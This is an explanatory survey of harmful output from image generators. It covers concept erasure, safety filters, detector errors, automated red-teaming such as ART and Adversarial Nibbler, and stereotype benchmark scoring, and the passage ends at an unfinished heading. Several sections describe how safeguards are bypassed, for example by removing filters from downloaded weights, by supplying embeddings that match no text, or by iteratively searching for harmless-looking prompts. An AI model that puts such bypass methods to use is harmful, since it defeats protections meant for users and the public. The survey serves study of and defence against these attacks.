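# Accidental and deliberate harm from image generators: concept erasure, adversarial unlearning and stereotype benchmarks

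## How image generators work and who can cause a harmful image

A text-to-image model, or image generator, is a neural network that turns a written description (the prompt) into a picture. Much of the research on harmful output uses Stable Diffusion, a family of generators whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download. Developers train text-to-image models on huge collections of captioned images scraped from the internet. Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues (2024) note in *STEREO* that these models can memorise training images and produce sexual, prohibited or copyright-infringing pictures.

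Some people ask for harmful images on purpose. Others get them by accident, after typing a harmless prompt or training the model further on harmless data. Researchers have tried to reduce both kinds of harm with concept erasure, which changes a trained generator so that it no longer depicts a chosen concept, such as nudity or one artist's style. Separate work has produced stereotype benchmarks, which use fixed sets of prompts and a scoring rule to measure how far a model's pictures of people follow social stereotypes. How much protection a safeguard gives depends on which part of the generator it changes and which parts the user can access.

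### From prompt to picture

Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, a design from Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it little by little to make a picture. Doing this on every pixel takes a lot of computation, so Rombach and colleagues first trained an encoder $\mathcal{E}$, which compresses an image $x$ into a smaller grid of numbers $z = \mathcal{E}(x)$, and a decoder $\mathcal{D}$, which rebuilds the image from that grid. The diffusion model removes noise from the compressed grid, called the latent image, and the decoder then turns the result into a picture.

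1. The text encoder splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words), adds markers for the beginning and the end, and pads the result to a fixed length. It outputs an embedding, a list of numbers for each token. Stable Diffusion uses the text encoder of CLIP, a model that maps texts and images into the same space of numbers.
2. The program draws a latent image of pure random noise, $z_T$.
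3. The noise predictor, a network of a type known as a U-Net, estimates how much of the current latent image is noise. The prompt's embedding influences this estimate.
4. The program removes part of the estimated noise and returns to step 3. Diffusion models commonly need between 25 and 1,000 such rounds.
5. The decoder turns the final latent image, $z_0$, into the picture.

The prompt enters at step 3 through cross-attention, which Rombach and colleagues write as

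$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V .$$

The queries $Q$ come from the latent image, one for each location. The keys $K$ and values $V$ come from the prompt's embedding, one of each for every token, and $d$ is the length of a query or key. The more closely a location's query matches a token's key, the more that token's value contributes to that location. The softmax turns the matches into weights that add up to one. Since the words of the prompt affect the image only through the cross-attention layers, several erasure methods edit only those layers.

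To train the noise predictor, developers take a captioned image, compress it, add a known amount of noise and penalise the network for misjudging that noise. In the notation of Srivatsan and colleagues, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LDM}} = \mathbb{E}_{z_t,\,t,\,p,\,\epsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,1)}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \mathcal{Y}_\psi(p))\rVert_2^2\right].$$

Here $p$ is the caption, $\mathcal{Y}_\psi$ is the text encoder with weights $\psi$, and $\mathcal{Y}_\psi(p)$ is the caption's embedding, which many papers shorten to $c$. The noise $\epsilon$ comes from a standard normal distribution. The timestep $t$ sets how much noise the training program adds to the latent image, and $z_t$ is the noisy result. The noise predictor $\epsilon_\theta$ has weights $\theta$. The squared double bars denote the sum of squared differences between true and predicted noise, and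 $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over images, captions, timesteps and noise draws. The loss is computed the same way for harmful and harmless images, so the network improves at whichever kinds the data contain.

A predictor trained this way follows prompts rather loosely. The usual remedy is classifier-free guidance, from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. Their models drew images of a given class, such as a breed of dog, and took a class label where Stable Diffusion takes a prompt. During training they replaced the label at random with an empty placeholder, so that one network learned to predict noise both with a label and without. In a text-to-image model the prompt takes the label's place. At generation time the program computes both predictions, with the prompt and without it, and exaggerates the difference:

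$$\tilde{\epsilon}_\theta(z_t,t,c) = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t) + \alpha\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)\right].$$

The term $\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)$ is the prediction without a prompt, $\tilde{\epsilon}_\theta$ is the combined prediction that the denoising step uses, and $\alpha$ is the guidance scale. At $\alpha = 0$ the prompt has no effect, and at $\alpha = 1$ the formula gives the prediction with the prompt. *SafeGuider* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gives 7.5 as the typical value. Ho and Salimans wrote the same formula with a weight $w$, where $\alpha = 1 + w$. A higher scale makes pictures fit the prompt better and vary less.

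The bracketed term is a direction from "any picture" towards "a picture of $c$", so a negative sign in front of it steers the denoising away from $c$. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), a widely used erasure method from 2023, trains the model's weights to reproduce this reversed direction.

### Where a safeguard can act

A developer can remove unsafe images from the data before training. Srivatsan and colleagues object that this takes a lot of computation, is impractical to repeat for each new concept, and often lowers image quality. Filtering also doesn't prevent all unsafe images. According to Qi and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 1.4 had no built-in safety measures and version 2.1 was trained on filtered data, but attackers could still get unsafe images from the later version.

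A prompt filter checks the text before the model runs. Qi and colleagues tested commercial filters of this kind against their own, and attack success on the commercial ones ranged from about 2% to 99% depending on the service and the attack. An output filter checks the finished picture. Stable Diffusion's own filter compares each picture with 20 sensitive concepts, and the program shows a black image when it finds a match. In *UnsafeBench*, a test of such classifiers by Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024), that filter reached an F1 score of 0.833 on real sexual images but only 0.727 on AI-generated ones. (F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of harmful images caught; 1 is perfect.)

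The remaining option is to change the model's weights after training, as most concept erasure methods do. Some related methods leave the weights unchanged and alter the guidance formula during generation.

### Four cases of intent and access

An ordinary user prompts or fine-tunes a model without wanting to produce harmful images, while a deliberate attacker tries to make it produce images that its safeguards should prevent. A person's access to the model matters as much as their intent. The survey *Responsible Diffusion* (Wei, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes black-box access, where a person sees only the images the model returns, from white-box access, where the person has its parameters, architecture and code. White-box access is common in the open-source community, according to the survey.

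| Who | What they know | What they can change | What can still protect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user who prompts | Their own request | The prompt | Filtered data, prompt filter, output filter, changed weights |
| Ordinary user or provider who fine-tunes | Their own harmless data; usually not which concepts the developer erased | The weights, wholly or through a small add-on | Both filters, if whoever runs the model keeps them on; filtered data and changed weights as far as they survive the new training |
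| Deliberate attacker with prompts only | The pictures or refusals that come back | The prompt, over many attempts | The same four as for the ordinary user who prompts, now under repeated probing |
| Deliberate attacker with the weights | Parameters, architecture, code | Prompt, embedding, weights, generation program | Filtered data and changed weights, until further training undoes them |

Ordinary users may never learn that a safeguard exists. Qi and colleagues, citing the ART red-teaming study, point out that careless wording can lead to unsafe pictures, and a refusal or a black square is a poor answer to a user who was only careless. The model can also be the source of harm. According to *SPQR* (Alam, Saadi and colleagues, 2025), a safe prompt can produce an unsafe picture when biases in the training data tie its words to unsafe content. A prompt filter can't catch this, so protection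 depends on the output filter and the model's weights.

People who fine-tune an image generator can weaken its safeguards without realising it, even if their training data is harmless. Alam and colleagues call such a person an unintentional attacker. If a company fine-tunes a model and offers it as a hosted service, the service's filters can still catch some of what the model's own safeguards now miss. A hobbyist running a model at home has such filters only if the software includes them.

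A deliberate attacker's options depend mostly on whether the model runs as a hosted service or has public weights. A hosted service runs the model on the operator's machines, where the operator's software checks the prompt before generation and the picture afterward. Both filters are programs separate from the weights, so someone who downloads the weights and runs the model on their own computer can delete the filters or never install them. Srivatsan and colleagues accordingly limit output filtering to the setting where the adversary can only send queries. Methods that alter the guidance formula have the same weakness, because whoever controls the generation program can restore the ordinary formula.

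The main argument for concept erasure is that it changes the weights themselves, so the change is included when someone downloads the model. However, someone limited to prompts must go through the text encoder, while someone with the weights can skip it and give the noise predictor an embedding that corresponds to no text. There are far more of these embeddings than prompts, and a method that withstands every typed prompt in a test may still fail against them. Erasure also does nothing about copies of the original model already in circulation. Anyone who wants unsafe pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 can use the unerased version, so erasure constrains an attacker who has the weights only if the developer applied it before the first release.

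### Measures

Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the erased concept appears again, so a lower rate is better for the defender. The rate depends on an automatic check for whether the concept is in the picture, and the check differs by concept. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026), for example, uses a body-part detector for nudity. For an artist's style, it counts an attack as successful when the artist is among a classifier's ten most likely labels, and for objects such as churches, only when the object is the most likely label.

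Two other measures track whether erasure has damaged the model for everyone else. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones. An image-recognition network, Inception, converts every image into a list of features, and then

$$\text{FID} = \lVert\mu_r - \mu_g\rVert_2^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right),$$

where $\mu_r$ and $\mu_g$ are the average features of the real and generated images, $\Sigma_r$ and $\Sigma_g$ are the covariance matrices that describe how the features vary together, and $\text{Tr}$ adds up a matrix's diagonal. Lower is better, and zero means that the two sets match in these statistics.

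The CLIP score measures how well one image $I$ fits its prompt $T$. It is the cosine of the angle between their CLIP embeddings $f_I(I)$ and $f_T(T)$:

$$\text{CLIPScore}(I,T) = \frac{f_I(I)\cdot f_T(T)}{\lVert f_I(I)\rVert_2\,\lVert f_T(T)\rVert_2}.$$

A higher CLIP score is better, though good scores are well below 1. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) reports a CLIP score of 0.303 and an FID of 31.1 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 after the concept of guns was erased from the model.

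Some papers also use the CLIP score as evidence that a concept is gone, but it is not reliable enough for that. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models*, generated images from prompts with and without the target word and scored each image against both versions of its prompt. The score distributions overlapped heavily for nudity and for Van Gogh's style.

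### Automatic detectors and their errors

Most studies of nudity rely on NudeNet, a detector trained on real photographs that labels exposed body parts and gives each a confidence score. Researchers choose the confidence threshold and which labels count, and their choices differ widely. The brain-localization paper counts any exposed body part above 0.45. *Beyond Text Prompts* sets the threshold at 0.6 and counts nine labels, including feet, armpits and bellies. *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (2026) uses 0.7 and four labels, and *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses 0.8 because lower thresholds gave false alarms. Nudity rates from different papers are therefore not comparable unless the settings match.

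Studies of NudeNet seem to conflict on whether it misses too many nude images or flags too many harmless ones. Liu and colleagues found that about 99% of its alarms were correct but that it caught only 50% to 57% of the nude images, which would mean that published attack success rates are too low. Papers from 2026 report the opposite problem. *VisualErase* (2026) lists blur, male torsos, covered people and armour among the causes of false alarms. Measured with NudeNet, two attacks on the paper's own erased model succeed 19.5% and 30.5% of the time, but a stricter check for recognisable anatomy finds no successes. *TEA* (2026) reports that NudeNet flagged 67.9% of images from FLUX.1-dev, a newer generator, before any erasure, while LLaVA-Guard flagged 11.5% of the same images.

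The rarity of real nudity after erasure cannot fully explain this. Liu and colleagues' figures imply that NudeNet wrongly flagged fewer than 1 in 100 clean images in their test, far too few to produce a rate of 30%. More likely, the pictures an erased model makes under attack, full of skin tones and half-formed bodies, are much harder to judge than ordinary clean images. *TEA* suggests something similar for FLUX, whose skin texture is more photorealistic. There is reason for caution, because both 2026 papers propose erasure methods that look better once the NudeNet alarms are discounted, and the FLUX comparison alone shows only that two detectors disagree. NudeNet can evidently err in either direction, depending on the images.

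Q16 covers a broader range of harm. It checks whether an image's CLIP embedding lies closer to a learned "morally positive" or "morally negative" reference. In Liu and colleagues' test, it caught fewer than 6% of AI-generated nudity cases, but Qu and colleagues consider sexual content outside its scope. For the categories it does cover, they measured F1 scores from 0.475 for harassment to 0.784 for shocking images. Many researchers flag an image if either Q16 or NudeNet does, and this combination scored 0.665. Disagreement over the human labels also limits these scores, since the three people who annotated the *UnsafeBench* images agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement.

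Because of Q16's record, Alam and colleagues replaced it with LLaVA-Guard, a vision-language model that rates images against written safety categories, and kept NudeNet alongside it. They compared the pair's classifications of 250 images with the majority vote of three human annotators. The macro F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for five categories, was 0.87. The pair wrongly flagged 10% of safe images and missed 11% of harmful ones.

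| Category | F1 | Safe images flagged | Harmful images missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 0.86 | 12% | 10% |
| Violence | 0.82 | 14% | 17% |
| Weapons | 0.88 | 10% | 8% |
| Brutality | 0.90 | 8% | 10% |
| Blood | 0.89 | 7% | 12% |

This is much better than the older detectors did in other tests, although the test sets differ and this one had only 250 images, an average of 50 per category. If the error rates carry over, a generator that made no harmful images would still score around 10% harmful, and gaps of a few points between two methods mean little.

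Liu and colleagues found that ResNet-50, the standard classifier for detecting objects, almost never reported a parachute or church that was absent, but it missed 30% of generated parachutes and 24% of generated churches. A model reported to no longer draw churches may therefore still draw some that the classifier missed.

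## Harmful images from harmless prompts

An ordinary user can get a violent or sexual picture from a prompt that contains no harmful word. Estimates of how often this happens vary widely, mostly because studies choose their prompts differently. Detectors flag roughly 1% of the pictures generated from photo captions or other safe prompts, and some or all of those flags may be errors. When researchers instead search for harmless-looking prompts that produce harmful pictures, more than half of the prompts they test produce at least one flagged picture.

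### Why it happens

A prompt describes only part of a picture. Someone who asks for a painting of a Greek goddess hasn't mentioned clothing, so the generator fills in that detail from what it learned from images with similar captions. If many of those images were nudes, the new picture may well be one too. *Beyond the Safety Tax* (2025) includes a test built on such associations, with 50 short prompts that each combine a country's name with an everyday word. The wording is harmless, but the prompts reliably lead to nudity. Negation also causes accidents because generators usually ignore words such as "not" and "nothing", according to *Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024). A user who asks for a picture without blood may therefore get one with blood.

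Some of these associations may come from the text encoder. CLIP learned from pairs of images and captions, so texts that accompany similar images tend to get similar embeddings. A harmless word that often appears beside sexual images can therefore end up close to openly sexual words. Alam and colleagues describe this as a safe prompt activating correlated directions in CLIP's embedding space. One can estimate such a direction from the average embeddings of unsafe and safe prompts, $\bar{c}_{\text{unsafe}}$ and $\bar{c}_{\text{safe}}$, and then remove it from the embedding $c$ of a new prompt:

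$$u = \frac{\bar{c}_{\text{unsafe}} - \bar{c}_{\text{safe}}}{\lVert \bar{c}_{\text{unsafe}} - \bar{c}_{\text{safe}} \rVert_2}, \qquad c' = c - (c\cdot u)\,u .$$

The product $c\cdot u$ measures how far the prompt lies along the unsafe direction $u$, and $c'$ is the embedding without that part.

If a single direction caused the problem, replacing $c$ with $c'$ should make the pictures safer. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, tested this on a generator they had trained without any images labelled unsafe. They calculated the direction from 400 unsafe and 400 safe prompts, then generated 16 pictures for each of 256 test prompts. The unsafe rate was 15.6% before the change and 16.8% after it, a difference within the margin of error. Replacing the whole encoder had a larger effect. The unsafe rate was 14.7% with ordinary CLIP and 9.6% with SafeCLIP, a version retrained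 to suppress unsafe content. The encoder evidently matters, but not through one direction that a developer could delete. However, nine in ten of the test prompts were adversarial, and the generator in the direction test used an encoder other than CLIP, so the result doesn't rule out Alam and colleagues' explanation of why harmless prompts produce harmful images in Stable Diffusion.

Training data is the other suspected cause. Qu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unsafe Diffusion*, estimated that 3.46% to 5.80% of training images were unsafe and named this as the root cause of unsafe output. To test the idea directly, Friedrich and colleagues trained the same generator on sets of roughly 8 million images that differed in their share of unsafe images. They made 10,000 pictures with each version, 1,000 from safe prompts and 9,000 from adversarial ones.

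| Unsafe share of training images | Pictures flagged, safe prompts | Pictures flagged, adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.2% | 18.3% |
| 1.2% | 0.9% | 22.8% |
| 5% | 1.0% | 28.2% |
| 9.6% | 0.5% | 29.2% |

Unsafe training images made the generator more likely to follow adversarial prompts but had no visible effect on its output for safe ones. Friedrich and colleagues attribute the remaining 1% to classifier noise and conclude that ordinary users don't notice the contamination.

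That conclusion may not hold for generators trained on scraped data. The experiment's training images came from other image generators, and software wrote or expanded most of the captions. Such captions tend to describe explicitly what a picture shows. A scraped nude photograph may have only a person's name as its caption, and such pairs could teach a generator to associate a harmless word with nudity. The test was also too small to detect a difference of a few tenths of a percentage point, which could still affect many people on a popular service.

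A generator can also combine harmless parts into a harmful picture. Friedrich and colleagues removed every training image that any of four safety classifiers flagged, but 13.6% of the pictures generated from their mostly adversarial test set were still unsafe. Cleaner training data alone would therefore not prevent every unsafe picture.

### ART: an automated search for bad cases

In *ART* (Automatic Red-Teaming), Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) built a system that searches for safe prompts that produce unsafe images. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

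1. A language model writes a prompt aimed at one of seven categories of harm, such as violence or hate, while avoiding harmful wording.
2. The image generator makes a picture from it.
3. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, compares the picture with the prompt and suggests how to bring the next picture closer to the category.
4. The language model rewrites the prompt, and the cycle repeats for 50 rounds.
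5. After the last round, four text detectors check every prompt. The generator makes five new pictures from each prompt that passes, and six image detectors check those.

Li and colleagues ran the search five times per category, which produced 255 prompts for each. They counted a prompt as a success if it passed the text check and at least one of its five pictures was harmful. A picture apparently counted as harmful if any one of the six image detectors flagged it. The average success rate was 56.25% for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 57.87% for version 2.1 and 63.31% for the larger Stable Diffusion XL. On version 1.5, the rate ranged from 49% for sexual content to 73% for violence. For comparison, the researchers ran 255 captions from MSCOCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, and 6.27% of them succeeded.

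These figures are a poor guide to the risk in everyday use. The search keeps adjusting its prompts towards harm, which an ordinary user has no reason to do. Each prompt also has five chances to produce a flagged image, and any of six detectors can flag it. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, two versions of Q16 account for 69% of the flags on ART's pictures. Q16 has a poor record on several kinds of harm, so some of ART's successes are probably false alarms. Li and colleagues also tested the generators without output filters or concept erasure, to measure the models themselves.

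The comparison with photo captions is more informative than the success rate alone, since both sets of prompts went through the same detectors. Detector error can't easily explain a ninefold difference unless the detectors are much less reliable on dark or violent-looking scenes, which ART's prompts would tend to produce. ART shows that many harmless-looking prompts produce harmful images and that software can find them quickly, at about 20 seconds per round.

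### How often ordinary prompts go wrong

Early figures on unsafe output mix accidents with misuse. In *Unsafe Diffusion*, 14.56% of pictures from four generators were unsafe. However, according to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, three of the four prompt sets came from the forum 4chan and the prompt-sharing site Lexica and were meant to represent deliberate misuse. The fourth consisted of photo captions.

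ART's caption test gives a better idea of the accident rate when the results are counted by picture rather than by prompt. Of the 255 captions, 248 passed the text check, and these produced 1,240 pictures. The six detectors raised 24 flags across 16 prompts, so they flagged between 16 and 24 pictures, or 1.3% to 1.9%. Li and colleagues attribute the flags mainly to the detectors' sensitivity. In Friedrich and colleagues' test, which used a different generator and detector, the rate for safe prompts was similar, at 0.5% to 1.5% depending on the training set.

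Neither result shows how often harmless prompts produce harmful images, because a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would give about the same numbers even if none of the images were harmful. The real rate on ordinary captions could be anywhere from near zero to a little over 1%, and only people checking the flagged images could narrow that range. Captions of everyday photographs are also tamer than the prompts people give image generators, which commonly ask for fantasy, horror and fashion.

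### The chance of seeing one over many pictures

Even a low rate adds up over many pictures. If each picture has a probability $p$ of being unsafe, and the pictures are independent of one another, the chance of at least one unsafe picture among $n$ is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n .$$

The lowest rate of flagged pictures in Friedrich and colleagues' tests with safe prompts was $p = 0.5\%$. Assuming every flag was correct, a user who makes 100 pictures at that rate has a $1 - 0.995^{100} \approx 39\%$ chance of getting at least one unsafe picture. The chance would be 63% at a rate of 1% and about 10% at a rate of 0.1%.

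Independence is a questionable assumption because some prompts are much riskier than others. When Friedrich and colleagues generated 16 pictures from each of 256 prompts, 57% of the prompts never gave an unsafe picture, 40% sometimes did and 2% did every time. If every picture had carried the same 15.6% risk of being unsafe, only about 7% of the prompts would have given no unsafe pictures. The prompts were mostly adversarial, but harmless ones probably vary in risk too.

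People often make several pictures from one prompt, which affects their chance of seeing an unsafe one. If 1 prompt in 100 gives an unsafe picture half the time and the others never do, the average rate is 0.5%. A user who makes 100 pictures from 100 unrelated prompts then has a 39% chance of seeing at least one unsafe picture. With 25 prompts and four pictures from each, the chance falls to 21%, but a user who enters an unsafe prompt is likely to get several unsafe pictures.

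Risk also varies between users. If a tenth of them work on subjects that produce unsafe pictures 5% of the time and the rest face no risk, nearly all of that tenth will see an unsafe picture within 100 attempts, but only about 10% of users overall will. The expected number of unsafe pictures is 0.5 per 100 in all of these cases. The 39% figure is therefore best read as an estimate for someone with varied prompts and subjects of average risk.

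### Accident or attack?

People can search for such prompts too. Quaye and colleagues ran the first round of a public competition, the Adversarial Nibbler Challenge, from July to October 2023. Participants typed a prompt, saw up to 12 pictures from DALL·E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion, and submitted any harmful picture they found. The round produced over 10,000 pairs of prompts and pictures with automatic safety labels. Participants submitted about 1,500 of these, and five trained raters checked each submission. More than half of the submissions involved sexual imagery and about a fifth involved violence. Participants also reported many stereotyped pictures, but the raters rarely agreed with those reports.

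Quaye and colleagues looked for prompts they call "implicitly adversarial", which trigger unsafe images for reasons that aren't obvious. OpenAI used a similar category when it tested DALL·E 2, "spurious content", for explicit or suggestive images generated from prompts that are neither. Both definitions describe the prompt and the image but leave out the user's intention, which separates an ordinary user from a deliberate attacker.

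There is some reason to treat the competition's results as accidents. Participants labelled half of the submissions "no concrete attack used", which the form explained as a failure with no clear cause. An ordinary user could have typed many of the same words.

The raters' judgments suggest otherwise. At least three of the five chose the "no concrete attack" label for only 342 submissions, fewer than half of the 754 for which participants had chosen it. For about 48% of submissions, fewer than three raters considered the prompt safe. By the raters' judgments, only about 31% of submissions paired a safe prompt with an unsafe image. The participants were also competing for points and places on a leaderboard. They tried about 12,000 different prompts to find the roughly 1,240 they submitted, and one person tried more than 7,000.

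Automatic text classifiers passed 69% of the prompts that the raters didn't consider safe. Quaye and colleagues explain that people notice contextual hints of intent that the classifiers miss. ART relied on text detectors to decide which prompts were safe, so this finding weakens its claim to have used only safe prompts. ART's training examples came from a search of Lexica for 81 keywords related to harm, and some of the people who wrote those prompts may have wanted disturbing pictures.

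The same prompt can be an accident or an attack, depending on the user's intent. To estimate how often accidents happen, researchers need a sample of what ordinary users type. Searching for harmful outputs, whether with software or contest participants, can show that a weakness exists but not how often users encounter it by accident. ART and Adversarial Nibbler are therefore better evidence about what a patient attacker can find than about the risk to ordinary users.

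### Newer generators and offensive text

Newer generators don't appear to be safer on tests of this kind. Friedrich and colleagues ran their prompts through 17 open-weight generators released between October 2022 and early 2026, and the share of unsafe pictures rose by about 6 percentage points per year. Nine-tenths of these prompts were adversarial, so the trend mostly reflects how readily the models produce harmful pictures on request.

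Some of the increase may reflect better models. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 with five multimodal language models, which handle text and images in a single system. The multimodal models made more unsafe pictures from unsafe prompts. To find out why, the researchers took 50 complicated prompts from 4chan and wrote a harmless version of each. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large produced garbled pictures for 80% of the originals and 75.5% of the harmless versions, while none of the multimodal models exceeded 5.5% on either set. The safety classifier classified 99.4% of the garbled pictures from unsafe prompts as safe, so a model could score well on safety by failing to draw anything recognisable.

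The effect on harmless prompts is less clear. Leng and colleagues warn that models with a deeper understanding of context are more likely to produce unsafe pictures from indirect or vague requests. Better understanding could also prevent accidents, for instance if a model correctly leaves something out when asked. Their main test used only unsafe prompts, so it can't show which effect is larger.

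Early diffusion models could rarely write legible words in a picture. Newer ones can, so their pictures may also contain written insults, slurs or sexual terms. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (Kumar, Blanchard and colleagues, 2025) tested five generators, including Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX and Infinity. The prompts contained the offensive word, so the results concern deliberate requests and how well filters catch the pictures.

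Filters designed for unsafe scenes missed most of the pictures. Stable Diffusion's own filter flagged 27% to 46% of them, depending on the generator, and a second image detector flagged 6% to 16%. Kumar and colleagues instead extracted the words with text-recognition software and ran a toxicity detector on them. This caught 91% of the pictures from FLUX, which produces the most legible text, but only 50% of those from Stable Diffusion XL. Small spelling errors were enough to make the software miss insults that a person could still read.

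Offensive text can also appear by accident. Kumar and colleagues give the example of the name of a disease, which is unremarkable on a hospital sign but can read as a sexual remark about an ethnic group when it appears beside certain people. A filter that checks only the prompt would miss this because the name is an ordinary medical term, and so would a toxicity detector that checks only the extracted words. To catch it, a filter would have to check the words together with the people and setting around them. Kumar and colleagues don't measure how often this happens.

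## What stereotype benchmarks measure

Stereotyping is the clearest case of harm without an attacker. A user who asks for "a doctor" leaves the generator to choose the doctor's gender, age and race. The problem appears only across many pictures from the same prompt, when nearly all of them show men. Nothing is wrong with any one picture of a male doctor, so a filter that checks one picture at a time can't detect the problem.

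Researchers use stereotype benchmarks to measure such patterns. A benchmark gives developers a number but doesn't protect anyone, because reducing stereotypes takes a separate change to the model or the prompt. (STEREO, despite its name, is an erasure method and not a stereotype benchmark.)

Researchers were testing image generators this way by 2022. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) summarises two 2023 papers that later benchmarks often cite. Bianchi and colleagues found that DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion depicted occupations according to historical stereotypes rather than today's workforce. Luccioni and colleagues, in *Stable Bias*, examined pictures of 150 occupations and found that men and white people dominated them.

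### From prompts to a score

Most benchmarks follow roughly the same steps.

1. Researchers write neutral prompts, which leave out the attribute they want to study. "A photo of a nurse" is neutral about gender.
2. The generator makes several pictures from each prompt, starting from different random noise.
3. A classifier, or sometimes a person, labels the apparent gender, age or race of the person in each picture. Generated people have no identity of their own, so the label describes only how they look.
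4. The researchers count the labels and compare each group's share with a reference distribution, meaning the shares they would expect from an unbiased generator.
5. A formula turns the difference into a score.

Li, Shi and colleagues, in *T2ISafety* (2025), base their score on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\parallel Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)} .$$

Here $P(x)$ is the share of pictures that show group $x$, and $Q(x)$ is that group's share in the reference. The divergence is zero when the two distributions match. Suppose that ten pictures show nine men and one woman, and the reference is an even split. Then

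$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.529 - 0.161 = 0.368 .$$

The result is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. *T2ISafety* gives each of the $n$ groups an equal share in the reference, which simplifies the divergence to $\log n - H(P)$, where the entropy $H(P)$ measures how evenly the pictures are spread over the groups. The divergence is largest, at $\log n$, when every picture shows the same group. Li, Shi and colleagues divide by $\log n$ to get a score between 0 and 1, so that they can compare scores for gender (two groups), age (four) and race (five). In the example, the score is $0.368/\ln 2 \approx 0.53$.

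The score gives the size of an imbalance but not its direction, so nine women and one man score 0.53, the same as nine men and one woman. Among the 15 models in *T2ISafety*, gender scores ranged from 0.002 to 0.394, or splits from about 53/47 to 85/15. Race scores ranged from 0.204 to 0.833, and race was the least balanced of the three attributes in every model.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 has the lowest gender score, but it may still favor one gender on individual prompts. Suppose a generator draws every mechanic as a man and every nurse as a woman, with equal numbers of each. It would score 0 if the pictures were pooled, but 1 if each prompt were scored separately and the results averaged. The main text of *T2ISafety* doesn't specify how it combines its 236 fairness prompts, though a score of 0.002 suggests that it pools the pictures. If prompts were scored separately, with ten pictures each,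 chance imbalances would give even a perfectly balanced generator an average of about 0.08.

Other results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 also suggest that opposite imbalances cancel out. In *BiasIG*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) found women in 90% of the model's pictures of "an attractive person", while Gupta and Brown found men in 77% of its pictures of people at work.

### Which reference is right?

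Researchers disagree about what an unbiased generator would draw. The table compares ten pictures, nine of men and one of a woman, with an even split and the US workforce figures that Gupta and Brown use.

| Reference | Women in the reference | Divergence (nats) | Divided by ln 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| US scientists | 48% | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| US engineers | 16% | 0.02 | 0.02 |
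| US nurses | 87% | 1.53 | 2.20 |

The same pictures look almost perfect if they show engineers and very poor if they show nurses. (The score for nurses exceeds 1 because dividing by $\ln 2$ keeps the result in range only when the reference is an even split.)

A target of equal shares doesn't require anyone to choose a country or collect statistics, and it doesn't preserve past exclusion from a profession. But a generator that matched the US workforce exactly would still score badly on engineers. Comparing the images with real-world statistics can show whether a generator exaggerates an imbalance or only reproduces it.

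Real-world shares depend on which population the researchers choose. Luo and colleagues use United Nations population figures for general prompts and US labour statistics for occupations, and they describe both as practical proxies rather than universal targets. Even within one country, an ordinary word may not match a statistical category. Women make up about 29% of US janitors but 89% of maids and housekeepers, so Gupta and Brown used a weighted average of 46% for "cleaner". Their figure for "scientist" covers fields from physics, at about 20% women, to psychology, at about 75%.

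A third view is that the reference should depend on the prompt. A request for a street scene in medieval Japan implies something about the people in it, so neither equal racial shares nor today's world population would fit. This matches how people use image generators, but someone has to decide what each prompt implies, and that person may rely on the stereotypes the benchmark is supposed to detect.

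Some papers use a reference without calling it one. In *ContextBias*, Kolli, Emami and colleagues (2026) define "bias intensity" as $1 - H(P)/\log n$, which is exactly the *T2ISafety* score with equal shares as the reference. Li, Shi and colleagues interpret a low value as fairness. Kolli and colleagues say only that a high value shows concentration, since an occupation may have real visual regularities. They say that calling a pattern a stereotype takes a separate moral judgment. Their reading is safer because the formula doesn't distinguish harmful associations from harmless ones.

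The choice of formula also affects how serious a result looks. *BiasIG* compares the vector of generated shares $\mathbf{p}$ with the vector of reference shares $\mathbf{q}$:

$$S = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{q}}{\lVert\mathbf{p}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{q}\rVert} + 1\right).$$

A higher score means less bias. When the target is an even split, a set of pictures showing nine men and one woman scores 0.89, and a set showing ten men still scores 0.85. Shares can't be negative, so no set can score below 0.5. The eight models in *BiasIG* scored between 82 and 89 out of 100, averaged over sex, age and race. These high scores are in the range that the formula gives to heavily skewed pictures.

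### When the user names the attribute

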